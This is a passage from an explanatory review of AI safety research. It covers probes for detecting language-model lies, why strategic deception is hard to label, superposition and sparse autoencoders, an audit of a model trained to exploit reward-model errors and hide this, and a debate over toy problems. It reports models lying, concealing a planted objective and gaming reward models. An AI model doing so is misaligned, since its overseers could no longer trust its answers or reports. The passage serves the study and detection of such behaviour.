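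When the researchers gave an unaltered model the same secret about the user's gender in its prompt, the first probe again scored 0.50, while the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. The first probe failed to generalise to this kind of lie, whether it came from a prompt or from training, but the second had trouble only after fine-tuning.

A separate language model that read the reasoning as well as the reply scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. This is partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence about models whose reasoning is hidden.

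Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. It is unknown whether this also holds for models trained to lie.

An accurate probe may not identify the direction a model uses when it lies. Bajwa and Poesio found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression gave the best direction for detecting deception, but the difference between average activations gave a better direction for steering the model to deceive. The reverse was true for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false claim.

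### Why deception is hard to label

Researchers can check a probe for the Othello board against the correct answers, because the rules determine the colour of every disc. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers have no comparable set of correct answers for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

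Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened, without necessarily having any idea of what its attacker will think. Similarly, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be responding only to the name. Researchers can test whether deception is strategic by changing what the other party seems to believe and checking whether the behaviour changes to match, but they have to investigate each case carefully.

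Role-play is another reason deception is hard to identify. A model that plays a dishonest trader may be trying to mislead someone, or it may be following an instruction to write fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case a false answer may be sincere.

Labels are often wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for one set of supposed lies, and its answers differed from the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Models' confessions are also unreliable. The ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B, which had no planted objective, falsely confessed to having one or to related behaviour on 4 of 22 questions.

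Both teams also discuss a circular problem. To label a reply as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believed something else, which already requires a way of detecting the lie. Their test cases will therefore tend to be lies that are relatively easy to expose. A detector trained on simpler lies might still work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm this without some trustworthy examples of strategic lies.

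### From superposition to audits

Toy models have also influenced safety work through the idea of superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied it in a small network that compresses a list of features x and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A network can store two features in a single number h, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the network rebuilds (1, 0). If only the second is present, h is −1 and it rebuilds (0, 1). If both are present, they cancel and it wrongly rebuilds (0, 0). When each feature is present independently 5% of the time, both are present in only one input in 400, so sharing the dimension causes few errors.

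Elhage and colleagues found that their networks learned such arrangements when features were rare, but kept only the most important features when features were common.

If language models do the same, single neurons will often respond to unrelated things, and researchers will need another way to separate the features. This need was a main motivation for sparse autoencoders. The method builds on decades of earlier work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out, so it did not originate with the toy model. By mid-2024, researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters.

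In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the use of planted objectives in an audit. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Cooney and colleagues consider this one of the best-verified cases of a planted objective because the model also exploited errors that the researchers had held out to test whether the objective generalised.

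Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. Since the successful teams had several advantages, the comparison does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

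A Google DeepMind team reported less encouraging results the same year. Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, including on unfamiliar kinds of request. This fits the weak results for such features in Mueller and colleagues' tests. The DeepMind team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

The two findings concern different uses of sparse autoencoders. An auditor who does not know what to look for needs a list of possible features to explore, whereas training a probe requires labelled examples of something already identified. Sparse autoencoders could help with exploration and still be a poor choice for probing.

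### Whether toy problems are too easy

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that toy problems differ from real ones in kind as well as in size. Explaining how a network performs modular addition partly means recovering a short program from its behaviour, and short programs are the kind people can write and recognise. Someone who studied only simple algorithms for searching and adding would not seem to be making much progress towards software that writes programs in general. Casper also thinks that toy work should eventually lead to tools that compete with other methods, but saw no clear trend in that direction after about six years of research on circuits.

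Defenders reply that understanding small mechanisms has benefits that are hard to predict, and that toy problems have often led to useful theories in other sciences. Casper accepts the general point but doubts that such work benefits safety more than AI development as a whole.

The maze agents are good evidence for the value of synthetic tasks. They gave researchers a concrete example of a capable system with the wrong goal, and a remedy whose effect could be measured. This contribution concerned what a reward can and cannot specify, so it did not depend on the agents' circuits resembling a language model's. The record for detection tools is weaker. Probes that worked on instructed lies often failed on other lies, and sparse autoencoders performed worse than a simpler method on DeepMind's task. Barez and colleagues also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with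 the failures that behavioural tests miss.

Neel Nanda, whose own work includes the modular-addition and Othello studies, warns against detailed research plans built on toy models that never include a check on real language models, which are much messier. This warning is compatible with starting small. Researchers did check Llama for the circular representations found in modular-addition models, and found that Llama used them for a different algorithm.

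The check is not possible when a toy model has a property that present language models lack but later ones may acquire, such as a stable plan for reaching an unintended goal. Studying the property early could save time, but researchers cannot tell whether they have chosen the right toy model until a language model with that property exists.
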